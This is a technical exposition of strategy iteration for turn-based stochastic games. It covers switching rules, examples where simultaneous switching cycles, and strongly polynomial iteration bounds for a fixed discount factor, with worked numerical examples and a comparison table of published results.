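With Max's strategy fixed, Min faces a Markov decision process. The standard method for it is policy iteration, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1960. Policy iteration is strategy iteration with only one player. It solves the linear equations for Min's current strategy, switches to actions with a negative gain, and repeats until there are none. Strategy iteration for two players therefore runs this loop inside each of its own iterations.

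The inner loop can start from Min's previous reply, which is often nearly right. In the example, the whole computation takes three systems of linear equations if Min starts with b1:

| Max | Min | Totals | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | b1 | 10 and 12 | b2 is worth 12.1, so Min stays; a2 is worth 10.8, so Max switches |
| a2 | b1 | 14.21 and 15.79 | b2 is worth 15.70, so Min switches |
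| a2 | b2 | 13.66 and 15.17 | b1 is worth 15.29 and a1 13.29, so nobody switches |

The totals go up and then down. Only the totals after a completed best reply have to rise from one iteration to the next. Here, that total from state 1 rises from 10 to 13.66.

Linear programming can also find the best reply. Delete the actions that Max isn't using, then maximise v(1) + … + v(n) subject to one constraint for each remaining action a, where s is the state of a:

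v(s) ≤ r(a) + γ · Σₜ p(t|a) v(t).

If a list satisfies these constraints, a round of value iteration on the reduced game never lowers any of its entries, and repeated rounds converge to the totals of Min's best reply. No such list can therefore exceed those totals in any state. The totals themselves satisfy the constraints, so they are the maximum. When Max plays a1, the constraints reduce to v(1) ≤ 10, v(2) ≤ 3 + 0.9·v(1) and 0.55·v(2) ≤ 2.2 + 0.45·v(1). The solution is v(1) = 10 and v(2) = 12. In state 2, the constraint for b1 holds with equality, so b1 is Min's best reply.

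This doesn't extend directly to the whole game. If Max still had a choice in s, v(s) would have to be at least as large as the worth of each action there. The objective would need to push v(s) down in Max's states and up in Min's. For a constant γ, Zhong and Ye (2026) get around this in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* by writing a finite sequence of evaluation and improvement steps as a single linear program of polynomial size, whose solutions give the optimal values. Their model, in which a decision maker faces an adversary who picks payoffs and probabilities from an allowed set, includes turn-based stochastic games.

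The cost of strategy iteration with an inner policy iteration has a simple structure, which Zhong and Ye's bound for their model also follows:

outer iterations × [ inner iterations × (n³ + cost of checking Min's actions) + cost of checking Max's actions ].

The n³ comes from solving n linear equations, and checking an action takes about n operations. With a single player, each iteration solves only one linear system, so the inner loop is needed only when there is an opponent. Several variants save time by stopping the inner loop early and using an inexact reply.

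### Which switches to make

The correctness proof needs only that Max makes at least one improving switch and no harmful one. If ten states have an improving action, Max can switch in any of them or in any combination. A switching rule settles the choice:

| Rule | Switches in one iteration |
|---|---|
| All states at once (Howard's rule) | The best action in every state that has an improving one |
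| One state at a time | A single improving switch, for example the first in a fixed order |
| Dantzig's rule | The single switch with the largest gain in the whole game |

The single-switch rules come from the simplex method, a linear programming algorithm that moves between candidate solutions by exchanging one variable at a time. In a game with one player, an exchange is a switch in one state, so Howard's rule makes many exchanges at once. Bland's rule picks the first improving switch in a fixed order. *Solving Simple Stochastic Games with few Random Nodes faster using Bland's Rule* (2019) applies it to games without discounting.

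Switching everywhere at once can take fewer iterations than switching one state at a time. In a game made of ten separate copies of the running example, with Max starting from a1 in all of them, the all-at-once rule makes ten switches in its first iteration and stops after the second. Dantzig's rule needs eleven iterations because it makes one switch in each of the first ten.

Dantzig's rule still makes steady progress. Let G be the largest gain on offer. Suppose Max changed to an optimal strategy while Min kept playing τ. Every action in that play has a gain of at most G, so the total would be at most v(s) + G/(1 − γ). An optimal strategy guarantees v*(s) against any opponent, so

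v*(s) − v(s) ≤ G/(1 − γ) for every state s.

Summed over the n states, Max's shortfall is at most n·G/(1 − γ). The switch with gain G removes at least G of this total, which is at least a fraction (1 − γ)/n of it. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, each iteration removes at least a thousandth of the remaining shortfall. The bound of G/(1 − γ) on the shortfall at each state also helps decide when to stop early, whichever switching rule is used. In the running example, G is 0.8 when Max plays a1, so a1 is at most 8 worse than optimal. The actual shortfall is 3.66.

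In *Toward Solving 2-TBSG Efficiently*, Jia, Wen and Ye (2019) proved the fraction (1 − γ)/n for simplex strategy iteration, in which Max makes one switch by Dantzig's rule and Min then computes a full best reply. In deterministic one-player problems, Dantzig's rule takes a polynomial number of steps however close γ is to 1, a property the all-at-once rule lacks. Jia and colleagues hoped to extend this property to two players, but their bounds for two-player games still depend on γ.

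A large gain doesn't always mean a large improvement. With γ = 0.9, a gain of 1 in a state that play never revisits raises the total payoff from that state by 1. A gain of 0.5 for an action that leads straight back to its own state raises the total by 5, because Max collects it again at every step. Jia and colleagues' second algorithm, modified simplex strategy iteration, accounts for this by trying each switch on its own, computing Min's best reply to it, and keeping the switch that improves the values most. Each iteration therefore solves a one-player problem for every candidate switch.

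Without discounting, a switch can make a strategy worse when play isn't certain to end. Suppose that in a simple stochastic game Max's strategy sends the pebble from vertex x to a fair coin flip between the target and a trap, and from vertex y to x. Both vertices are worth 1/2, so moving from x to y looks as good as the coin flip. If Max makes this switch, the pebble moves between x and y forever, and both are worth 0. With a discount factor this cannot happen, because each step of delay reduces the payoff.

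### Why both players shouldn't switch at once

In 1969, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a method without the inner loop. After computing the totals of a pair of strategies, it switches both players to their greedy actions and solves one linear system for the new pair. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023) reports that Van der Wal later found this method faster in practice than value iteration. However, it can cycle through the same strategies.

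In a small example game, Max has three states, X1, X2 and X3, and Min has three, Y1, Y2 and Y3. From each state, the player moves to one of the opponent's states, either the one with the next number or the one with the previous number. The numbers wrap around, so 1 comes after 3. Max collects 1 for moving to the next number and nothing for moving to the previous one. Min pays nothing for moving to the next number and 1 for moving to the previous one. Nothing is random, and γ = 0.9.

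The solution is obvious: Max always collects and Min never pays, so every Max state is worth 5.26 and every Min state 4.74. Now suppose the players start with one mistake each. Max collects nothing in X1, and Min pays 1 in Y1. Letting both players switch at once gives these totals:

| Iteration | Mistakes in | X1 | X2 | X3 | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X1 and Y1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
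| 1 | X2 and Y2 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | X3 and Y3 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | X1 and Y1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Iteration 3 repeats iteration 0, so the mistakes move around the ring forever. In iteration 0, for example, Max gives up the payment in X2 to reach Y1, which is worth 10. But Y1 is worth 10 only because Min is making a mistake there, and Min corrects it in the same iteration. The values of Y1 and X2 then both drop to 0.

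The correctness proof fails at the same point. It requires every action of Min's to have a gain of at least 0, which holds only when Min is already playing a best reply. Strategy iteration from the same start computes Min's best reply first. Max then switches only in X1, and the algorithm stops after the next iteration.

The cycle appears for every γ above 1/2. With γ = 3/4 the game also turns into a simple stochastic game, since two fair coin flips after each move can end normal play with probability 1/4. Switching for both players has long been known to fail on simple stochastic games, and Chatterjee and colleagues give this as the reason to update only one player's strategy. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2025) cites a 1993 paper by Condon for the failure of such shortcuts.

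When the players move simultaneously, a single state with choices is enough. Van der Wal (1978), in *Discounted Markov games*, established that the method can loop forever in such games, as Badger and colleagues report. Ren, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games*, test their own algorithm on a classical counterexample with γ = 0.75. With the signs reversed so that the row player is Max, the payoffs are:

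| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 6, and the game ends with probability 2/3 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 1 |

Unless the game ends, play returns to the same table. If the future is first guessed to be worth 0, the players choose row 1 and column 1, and repeating this pair gives a total of 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12. If the future is worth 12, the entries become 12 and 9 in the first row and 11 and 10 in the second. Max now prefers row 2 and Min prefers column 2, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. If the future is worth 4, the entries become 6 and 7 in the first row and 5 and 4 in the second, so both players return to row 1 and column 1. The totals alternate between 12 and 4, while the true value is 8, from row 1 and column 2.

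Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proved that their method converges if the players' choices have little effect on which state comes next. As Raghavan states the condition, the amounts by which the players can change the probability of each next state must sum to at most (1 − γ)/γ for every current state. In the ring game the sum is 2, so their proof covers only γ up to 1/3.

Attempts to repair the method have had mixed results. Each of its steps is a step of Newton's method for solving Tv = v, which replaces the equations with their linear approximation at the current point and solves that. In 1991 Filar and Tolwinski proposed shortening the step until the sum of squared errors in Tv = v falls by enough. They published a proof that this always converges, but Badger and colleagues found a counterexample with three states and γ = 0.6, in which only Min has a choice. When the algorithm starts from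 zero, Min's two actions look equally good, and it may pick the wrong one. Any step in the resulting direction, however short, increases the sum of squared errors, so the search for an acceptable step never ends.

Badger and colleagues' own algorithm solves the linear system for both greedy strategies. It accepts the result, if necessary after some rounds of value iteration, only if the largest error in Tv = v shrinks by at least the factor γ. Otherwise it discards the result and does an ordinary round of value iteration from the old list. It therefore keeps value iteration's worst-case guarantee on the number of iterations.

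Both players can also change their strategies safely if they change one state at a time in a fixed order. Raghavan's algorithm for turn-based games checks the states in order until it finds one where the owner can gain by changing the action. It makes this change, recomputes the totals and starts again from the first state.

This procedure cannot cycle. The search reaches the last state only when neither player can gain by changing an action in any earlier state, so the two strategies are then an equilibrium of the game in which the last state's action is fixed. If Max owns the last state and changes the action there, the value of that game rises in at least one state and falls in none, so the old action can never return. The same argument applies to the second-to-last state while the last state's action stays fixed, and so on down the order. The totals can rise and fall along the way because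 both players make changes. The argument gives only an upper bound of 2ᴺ − 1 changes for N states with two actions each.

### Where the algorithm comes from

Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp extended Howard's method to two players in 1966, for a class of simultaneous-move games in which the players care about the average payoff per step. Eric Denardo independently did the same for discounted games in 1967. Both methods do a one-player computation in each iteration. Raghavan gives a version of Hoffman and Karp's algorithm for discounted games. It starts from zero values, finds Min's optimal strategy in each state's matrix game, and then solves Max's one-player problem against that strategy.

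Hansen and colleagues credit the algorithm for discounted two-player games to Rao, Chandrasekaran and Nair, who published it in 1973. The 1973 algorithm also covers games with simultaneous moves, but there it only approximates the solution and never terminates, because there are infinitely many randomised strategies to go through.

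## Iteration bounds for a fixed discount factor

Counting Max's strategies gives only an exponential bound on the number of iterations, but much better bounds hold if γ is fixed. Meister and Holzbaur proved decades ago that with one player the number of iterations is at most polynomial in the length of the input, which includes the digits of its numbers. According to Hansen and colleagues, the best bound for two players before 2010 was Littman's, which was also polynomial but still depended on the digits and essentially came from value iteration. The best bound in n and m alone was subexponential (less than exponential but more than any polynomial), and it applied to randomised variants of strategy iteration.

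The proof that strategy iteration is strongly polynomial uses two facts: each iteration multiplies the error in the values by at most γ, and every non-optimal strategy contains an action so far from optimal that no strategy can use it again after enough iterations. Unless stated otherwise, Max switches to the best action in every state that has an improving one. Max's strategy after k iterations is σ_k, and w_k is the list of totals that σ_k guarantees.

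### One iteration against one round of value iteration

The lemma that connects the two algorithms is

w_k ≤ T w_k ≤ w_{k+1} ≤ v*,

where each inequality holds in every state. It says that an iteration of strategy iteration raises the values at least as much as one application of the Bellman operator T, and never past the true values.

The proof uses the operator T_σ, which is T with Max restricted to the strategy σ. The list w_k is the fixed point of T_σ for σ = σ_k. Allowing Max every action can only raise the result, so T w_k ≥ w_k. The next strategy σ_{k+1} picks the best action at the totals w_k in each of Max's states, so T_{σ_{k+1}} w_k = T w_k. Applying T_{σ_{k+1}} repeatedly, starting from w_k, produces lists that converge to its fixed point, w_{k+1}. These lists never fall, because the first step doesn't lower w_k and a higher input never gives a lower result. The first of them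 is T w_k, so w_{k+1} ≥ T w_k.

In the two-state example, a1 guarantees 10 from state 1 and 12 from state 2. One Bellman update changes these numbers to 10.8 and 12, while one iteration of strategy iteration raises them to 13.66 and 15.17, the values of the game. Strategy iteration gains more because it counts the benefit of a2 every time play returns to state 1, while the update counts it for only one step.

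Since T shrinks distances by the factor γ and leaves v* unchanged, the lemma gives

‖v* − w_{k+1}‖ ≤ ‖v* − T w_k‖ ≤ γ·‖v* − w_k‖.

If value iteration starts from w₀, its list after k rounds also never exceeds w_k, because each update preserves the order of the two lists. Hansen and colleagues credit the one-player version to Meister and Holzbaur, among others, and suspect the two-player version was already folklore. The lemma compares numbers of iterations, not running times.

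### What a bad action costs

The error bound alone doesn't say when the strategy becomes optimal. For that we need to know how much a bad action costs. If Max has the action a in state s, define its loss at the optimal values as

loss(a) = v*(s) − [ r(a) + γ · Σₜ p(t|a) v*(t) ].

The loss is never negative, because v*(s) is the largest bracketed figure for any action at s. Each of Max's states has at least one action with loss 0, and a strategy that uses only such actions is greedy for v* and therefore optimal. In the example, a2 has loss 0 and a1 has loss 13.66 − 13.29 = 0.37.

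Let L_k be the largest loss of any action in σ_k, and let e_k = ‖v* − w_k‖ be the largest error. Then

L_k ≤ e_k ≤ L_k/(1 − γ).

For the left inequality, suppose σ_k uses action a in state s. Its guarantee satisfies w_k(s) = r(a) + γ·Σₜ p(t|a) w_k(t). Since w_k is at most v* in every state, replacing w_k with v* on the right-hand side shows that w_k(s) is at most v*(s) − loss(a), so the error in state s is at least loss(a).

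The right inequality follows from applying the formula for gains at the totals v*. At these totals, the gain of each of Max's actions is minus its loss, and none of Min's actions has a negative gain. So whatever Min does, Max falls short of v*(s) by at most the expected discounted sum of the losses along the play. If no loss exceeds L_k, this sum is at most L_k·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = L_k/(1 − γ).

The example reaches this upper limit. Playing a1 keeps the game in state 1, so Max loses 0.3655 at every step. The total discounted loss is 0.3655/(1 − 0.9) = 3.655, which is the difference between 13.655 and 10.

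These inequalities already bound the number of iterations. From the analysis of value iteration, every non-optimal action has a loss of at least g when the input numbers are fractions. In the example, g is 1/32,000. Once e_k is below g, σ_k contains no non-optimal action, and strategy iteration has finished. Starting from an error of 3.655 with γ = 0.9, this takes at most 111 iterations. But g shrinks exponentially as the input numbers get longer, so the bound on iterations grows with their length.

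### The worst action cannot come back

Hansen and colleagues avoid g by comparing the error with the loss of an action that the current strategy uses, an idea they adapted from Yinyu Ye's proof for one player. After enough iterations, the error is smaller than that loss, so the strategy can no longer use that action.

Some waiting time is necessary, because strategy iteration can drop an action and later return to it. Suppose Max is the only player, γ = 0.9, and there is no randomness. From the start, Max can go to a left room or a right room. The right room gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. In the left room, Max can stop with nothing or go on to a last room, where Max can stop with nothing or collect 10. The initial strategy goes left from the start and stops in both the left room and the last room.

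| Iteration | Total from the start | Total from the left room | Total from the last room | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | go right; collect the 10 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | walk on from the left room |
| 3 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 | go left |
| 4 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | none |

Iteration 1 drops going left, and iteration 3 brings it back. If there were a third route, one room longer and ending in a prize of 20, iteration 4 would drop going left again, this time because it isn't optimal.

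For the proof, let D_k be the sum of the shortfalls v*(s) − w_k(s) over all n states. Suppose σ_k is not optimal, and let a be its action with the largest loss, L_k. Summing the upper bound on the shortfall over the states gives D_k ≤ n·L_k/(1 − γ), so

loss(a) ≥ ((1 − γ)/n) · D_k.

Now suppose a later strategy σ_l also uses a. The shortfall in that state is then at least loss(a), so

D_l ≥ ((1 − γ)/n) · D_k.

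The comparison with value iteration limits D_l from the other side. The sum of n shortfalls is at most n times the largest, the largest has shrunk by the factor γ in each of l − k iterations, and the largest at iteration k is at most D_k. Together these give

D_l ≤ n · γ^(l−k) · D_k.

Both inequalities can hold only if γ^(l−k) ≥ (1 − γ)/n². The quantity D_k has cancelled, and with it everything that depends on the size or the digits of the payoffs. So a cannot appear in σ_l once

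l − k > log(n²/(1 − γ)) / log(1/γ).

For 100 states and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 109.3, so the worst action of any non-optimal strategy is never used again after 110 more iterations.

The rest is counting. Look at the strategy at iteration 0, and then at regular intervals just longer than this waiting time. As long as the strategy isn't optimal, it contains an action that will never appear in any of the later strategies examined, and there are only m actions to use up. Hansen and colleagues state the result as at most

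(m + 1) · (1 + log(n²/(1 − γ)) / log(1/γ)) = O( (m/(1 − γ)) · log(n/(1 − γ)) )

iterations. The simplification on the right uses log(1/γ) ≥ 1 − γ. With 100 states, ten actions in each and γ = 0.9, the exact expression is about 110,000. If Max owns half of the states, Max has 10⁵⁰ strategies.

The stream of payments that was hard for value iteration shows why the number of digits in the payments doesn't matter. Taking the single payment of 8.999991 instead of the stream worth 9 loses nine millionths, and the error of that strategy is also nine millionths. The proof compares the loss with the error, and bringing the two options closer in value shrinks both equally.

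### Why the discount factor has to be fixed

For constant γ, the bound is O(m log n) iterations. Each iteration consists of linear algebra, comparisons, and finding a best reply, which a one-player version of the same algorithm can do. The whole computation is therefore polynomial in n and m. Strong polynomiality, as Zhong and Ye define it, also requires the intermediate numbers to stay short. They do, because each list w_k solves a system of linear equations with coefficients from the input, which keeps its fractions from getting longer from one iteration to the next. In value iteration with exact fractions, the fractions can keep getting longer, because each round multiplies the previous ones by γ and the probabilities.

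If γ is part of the input, the factor 1/(1 − γ) can make the bound exponential. Some games with γ close to 1 do need exponentially many iterations.

### Ye's extra factor of n

Ye's proof, which circulated in 2010 and appeared in a journal in 2011, covers one player. It gives

O( (m·n/(1 − γ)) · log(n/(1 − γ)) )

iterations, both for Howard's all-at-once rule and for Dantzig's rule. Ye worked with the linear program for a Markov decision process. In that formulation, the losses are the amounts of slack in the constraints at the optimum, and a second linear program, the dual, records how often play uses each action.

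No linear program of comparable size was known for two-player games, so Hansen and colleagues derived the quantities in the proof directly from the game. For example, they replaced the dual variables with the expected discounted number of visits to each state. With one start from each of the n states, these visits add up to n/(1 − γ), which is the source of this factor.

Dantzig's rule makes the extra factor of n easy to see. Each of its switches removes at least the fraction (1 − γ)/n of the summed shortfall D_k, as the analysis of that rule showed. The worst action of σ_k can therefore return after l − k iterations only if

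(1 − γ)/n ≤ (1 − (1 − γ)/n)^(l−k),

and this fails after about (n/(1 − γ))·log(n/(1 − γ)) iterations. Multiplying by the number of actions gives Ye's bound. For 100 states and γ = 0.9, the waiting time is 6,908 iterations instead of 110.

Under Dantzig's rule, the largest error may not shrink for a while. In the game made of ten copies of the running example, it stays at 3.66 until the tenth copy is correct, although the sum of the shortfalls falls steadily from 68 to 0. For the all-at-once rule, Hansen and colleagues removed the factor of n by using the comparison to value iteration, which they describe as the only addition they needed.

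The derivation for Dantzig's rule doesn't depend on the number of players, as long as Min computes a full best reply after every switch. So it gives a bound of the same order for simplex strategy iteration, which Jia and colleagues also proved strongly polynomial for fixed γ. It doesn't cover a rule that takes the first improving switch in a fixed order, because that switch may have a tiny gain and barely reduce the shortfall.

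### Removing the logarithm of n

The number of states still appears in the waiting time because the proof adds up shortfalls over the states and then bounds the sum by n times the largest. Akian and Gaubert (2013), in *Policy iteration for perfect information stochastic mean payoff games*, avoid this loss by using only the largest error. Let a again be the worst action of σ_k. The two inequalities between losses and errors, together with the shrinking of the error, give

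e_l ≤ γ^(l−k) · e_k ≤ γ^(l−k) · L_k/(1 − γ).

As soon as γ^(l−k) is below 1 − γ, the error e_l is smaller than L_k, the loss of a, so σ_l can't contain a. The smallest whole number of iterations that guarantees this is

R = 1 + ⌊ log(1 − γ) / log γ ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The number of states doesn't appear in it.

The bound can also be based on fewer actions, because only Max's actions can be the worst action in one of Max's strategies, and every state has at least one action without loss, which never needs eliminating. Let A be the number of Max's actions minus the number of Max's states, which is the number of actions that each of Max's strategies leaves unused. Then strategy iteration stops after at most A·R iterations.

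In the game with 100 states, half of them Max's, and ten actions in each state, A is 450 and R is 22, so the bound drops from about 110,000 to 9,900. In the running example, A is 1 and the bound is 22, although the algorithm needs only one switch. For games with few choices, counting strategies gives a better bound. With two actions in each of Max's states, the new bound is smaller than the number of strategies when Max has at least eight states for γ = 0.9, or at least thirteen for γ = 0.99.

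For a game with 100 states, the three arguments give these waiting times before the worst action of a strategy is certain to be gone:

| Discount factor | Dantzig's rule | All at once, with the sum of shortfalls | All at once, with the largest error (any number of states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,060 | 15 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6,908 | 110 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 92,104 | 1,375 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,151,293 | 16,111 | 6,905 |

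The bound is O((A/(1 − γ))·log(1/(1 − γ))). Bruno Scherrer published a similar improvement for one player in 2013, in *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, with a bound of O((m/(1 − γ))·log(1/(1 − γ))) for Howard's rule and n times that for Dantzig's rule. Both improve on the earlier bounds by a factor of order log n.

In one version of their 2026 paper, Chatterjee and colleagues state that strategy iteration for two players converges in O((m/(1 − γ))·log(1/(1 − γ))) iterations, and present this as a logarithmic improvement over Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick. The 2013 bound already gave this improvement, with explicit constants and counting only one player's actions. Another version of the paper, which focuses on equations with negative coefficients, doesn't list the bound among its contributions. Zhong and Ye credit the sharper count to Akian and Gaubert,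 but their own proof uses a slightly longer waiting time, the smallest k with γᵏ < (1 − γ)/2, which is 29 for γ = 0.9.

### Counting the inner iterations

All these bounds count only Max's iterations. The same bound applies to the inner loop, with the roles exchanged. If B is the number of Min's actions minus the number of Min's states, policy iteration finds the reply after at most B·R switches. The number of linear systems is therefore at most

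(A·R + 1) · (B·R + 1),

where the extra 1 in each factor counts the final check that nothing improves. In the game with 100 states this comes to about 98 million systems. The estimate assumes that Min starts from scratch each time, so it ignores the benefit of reusing the previous reply. It also stays the same if Min runs the outer loop and Max the inner one, although the player with fewer unused actions then has the smaller bound on outer iterations.

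The bound that Zhong and Ye published in October 2026 covers both loops in their more general model with an adversary, the robust Markov decision process. For n states and fixed γ, the number of arithmetic operations and comparisons is

O( (A + 1) · [ (1 + G)·(n³ + C_in) + C_out ] ).

The number G controls how many inner iterations it takes to evaluate one strategy. C_in is the cost of finding the adversary's best choice in every state for the current strategy, and C_out is the cost of doing so for all of the decision maker's actions. In a turn-based game the adversary is Min, G is of the order of B for fixed γ, and each action takes about n operations to check. The total is then at most of the order of

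(A + 1) · (B + 1) · (n³ + m·n).

Separating the loops matters most when the adversary has a huge number of options. Suppose an action leads to each of 20 states with probability 0.05, but each probability may be off by up to 0.01. The adversary's extreme choices raise ten of the probabilities to 0.06 and lower the other ten to 0.04, so there are 184,756 of them. If we turn the problem into a turn-based game with one action for each extreme choice, m becomes exponential in the number of states, and the bound of Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick is too large to be useful. The bound A·R on the outer loop is unaffected, because only the decision maker's actions count toward it. The proof uses nothing about the adversary except that the operators T_σ preserve order and shrink distances.

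The difficulty is therefore in the inner loop. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) solved it for error margins of this kind in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*. Their proof tracks how much probability the adversary moves from one next state to another, rather than the adversary's extreme choices. It also uses a combinatorial fact about the leading binary digits of sums and differences of a fixed set of numbers. They proved a general theorem that implies this fact, and shortly afterwards Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, independently obtained a stronger version. Asadi and colleagues used these results to show that both loops are strongly polynomial for fixed γ.

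Zhong and Ye improved these bounds and extended the result to several other kinds of uncertainty, including sets that limit the total cost of moving probability between states. They showed that a strongly polynomial algorithm for arbitrary sets described by linear constraints would imply one for linear programming. Conversely, their linear program for fixed γ shows that a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming would imply one for these sets. OpenAI's strongly polynomial method for linear programming, which followed in November, therefore applies to the whole class. It gives a second strongly polynomial way to solve turn-based games with fixed γ, without using strategy iteration.

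### Uneven discounting and games that end by themselves

The proof also works if the discount factor varies from action to action, and even if it sometimes exceeds 1. What Akian and Gaubert need is that no pair of strategies lets distant payoffs keep their weight forever. For a given pair, the weight of a payoff k steps ahead eventually shrinks like a power of some number, the spectral radius of the matrix of discounted probabilities. Let ω be the largest such number over all pairs. If ω is below 1, strategy iteration stops after at most

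A · (1 + ⌊ log(1 − ω) / log ω ⌋)

iterations, which is the earlier bound with ω in place of γ.

For example, in a loop between states x and y where leaving x multiplies all later payoffs by 1.2 and leaving y multiplies them by 0.5, a full loop multiplies them by 0.6. The factor per step is ω = √0.6 ≈ 0.775. A Bellman update can increase the unweighted error in x. But if we divide errors in x by 1.549 before comparing them with those in y, every update multiplies the largest error by at most 0.775. In general, the proof finds a single set of weights that works for all pairs of strategies. Dividing the values by these weights doesn't change which action is best in a state, so strategy iteration visits the same strategies as before, and the argument about the worst action applies unchanged.

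A game without discounting also has this form if play is certain to end whatever the players do. The version of the paper by Chatterjee and colleagues that claims the logarithmic gain gives such games a bound of O((m/(1 − ω))·log(1/(1 − ω))) and describes it as the first extension of the strongly polynomial result to games with a target. Ending the game is the same as multiplying all later payoffs by zero, so this bound also follows from the 2013 theorem.

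Their paper shows how much the choice of measure matters. Consider a row of n vertices in which the pebble either stays put or advances, each with probability 1/2, and leaves the game at the end. With 20 vertices, the chance of leaving within 20 steps is about one in a million, so an analysis in blocks of n steps predicts extremely slow convergence. But ω is only 1/2, because the weights account for the initial delay, and once the pebble has had time to cross the row, the chance that it is still there roughly halves with every step.

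In the coin game where every tails sends the pebble back to the start, ω is close to 1. With 20 coin-flip vertices, it is about one two-millionth below 1, and the bound allows roughly 30 million iterations for each of Max's unused actions.

### Average payoffs

Hoffman and Karp's version of strategy iteration is for games with average payoffs, which have no discount factor. For Max's current strategy, it computes the average payoff η against Min's best reply, along with relative values v, which measure how much better or worse it is to start in one state than in another. Max then switches as before, and the algorithm stops when η + v = Tv, where T now has no discount.

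Akian and Gaubert prove a strongly polynomial bound for games with a state c such that, from every state and for every pair of strategies, the expected number of steps until the next visit to c is at most K. For example, in a board game that restarts after each match, c can be the opening position and K the longest expected length of a match, plus the step that resets the board.

The condition works like discounting. Let φ(s) be the longest expected time to the next visit to c from state s, over all pairs of strategies. Any action in s uses up one step and leads to states from which c may still be some way off, so

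φ(s) ≥ 1 + Σ_{t≠c} p(t|a) φ(t).

Since φ(s) is at most K, the sum on the right is at most φ(s) − 1 ≤ (1 − 1/K)·φ(s). If we weight each state by φ, the part of the future that lies before the next visit to c therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/K in every step. To bring in the average as well, the proof combines it with the relative values, scaled so that v(c) = 0, in the single list η + v(s)/φ(s). Strategy iteration on this list behaves exactly like strategy iteration with the discount factor 1 − 1/K, so it stops after at most

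A · (1 + ⌊ log K / log(K/(K − 1)) ⌋) = O(A·K·log K)

iterations. A return time of at most 10 steps gives the same bound as γ = 0.9, which is 22 iterations for each of Max's unused actions.

The requirement that play return to c under every pair of strategies, even very bad ones, excludes many games. In the ring game, where both players can move to the next or the previous number, play can alternate forever between X1 and Y2, or forever between X2 and Y3. These loops share no state, so no choice of c works.

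### The bounds side by side

In this table, n and m are the total numbers of states and actions, A is the number of Max's unused actions, and R is the waiting time 1 + ⌊log(1 − γ)/log γ⌋. In the rows without a discount factor, ω is the largest spectral radius and K is the bound on the return time. The iterations in all rows are Max's only.

| Authors | Year | Setting | Switching rule | Bound on the number of iterations |
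|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye | 2011 | One player | All at once, or Dantzig's rule | O((m·n/(1 − γ))·log(n/(1 − γ))) |
| Hansen and colleagues | 2010 | Two players | All at once | (m + 1)·(1 + log(n²/(1 − γ))/log(1/γ)) |
| Akian and Gaubert | 2013 | Two players | All at once | A·R |
| Scherrer | 2013 | One player | All at once | O((m/(1 − γ))·log(1/(1 − γ))) |
| Scherrer | 2013 | One player | Dantzig's rule | O((m·n/(1 − γ))·log(1/(1 − γ))) |
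| Zhong and Ye | 2026 | Two players, and robust Markov decision processes | All at once | A·k, for the smallest k with γᵏ < (1 − γ)/2 |
| Akian and Gaubert | 2013 | Two players, uneven discounting | All at once | A·(1 + ⌊log(1 − ω)/log ω⌋) |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | 2026 | Two players, no discounting, play certain to end | All at once | O((m/(1 − ω))·log(1/(1 − ω))) |
| Akian and Gaubert | 2013 | Two players, average payoff, return time at most K | All at once | A·(1 + ⌊log K/log(K/(K − 1))⌋) |

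## Iteration counts when the discount factor may approach 1

If γ is part of the input, the bound of A·R iterations is of little use. For γ = 1 − 2⁻²⁰, it allows 14.5 million iterations for each of Max's unused actions, and each additional bit in γ more than doubles this number.

The upper bound is large, but for decades nobody had an example on which the all-at-once rule was slow. Fearnley (2010), in *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration*, summarizes the earlier results for one player. Melekopoglou and Condon had found problems on which some rules that switch one state at a time take 2ⁿ − 1 steps. For the all-at-once rule, the worst known example took n + 6 iterations, while the best upper bound was on the order of kⁿ/n, where k is the largest number of actions in any state. Friedmann (2009), in *A Super-Polynomial Lower Bound for the Parity Game Strategy Improvement Algorithm*,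 constructed a family of two-player games on which the all-at-once rule takes exponentially many iterations.

### How the algorithm overlooks a large prize

The basic trick is easiest to see with one player and no discount, in a small example modelled on Fearnley's. Play ends at state y. State d0 gives a reward of 10 and leads to y. From each of d1, d2 and d3, Max can go to y with reward 0 or move to the next lower-numbered d-state with reward −1. From state b, Max can go to y with reward 0, go to any d-state and collect twice its number, or gamble. The gamble leads to a prize of 500 with probability 1/1000 and otherwise leaves Max in b with reward 0. Max can repeat the gamble until it succeeds, so it is worth 500.

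Suppose Max starts by going to y from everywhere except d0. The all-at-once rule then does this:

| Iteration | Max's choice in b | Total from b | Gain of the gamble | Best other gain in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y | 0 | 0.50 | 10, from d0 |
| 2 | d0 | 10 | 0.49 | 1, from d1 |
| 3 | d1 | 11 | 0.49 | 1, from d2 |
| 4 | d2 | 12 | 0.49 | 1, from d3 |
| 5 | d3 | 13 | 0.49 | none |
| 6 | gamble | 500 | | |

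An action's gain measures the benefit of using it once. One attempt at the gamble is worth about half a unit, so the rule chooses any alternative worth a whole unit instead. The row of d-states provides a new such alternative in each iteration, because d1 becomes attractive only after it has switched to d0, d2 only after d1 has switched, and so on.

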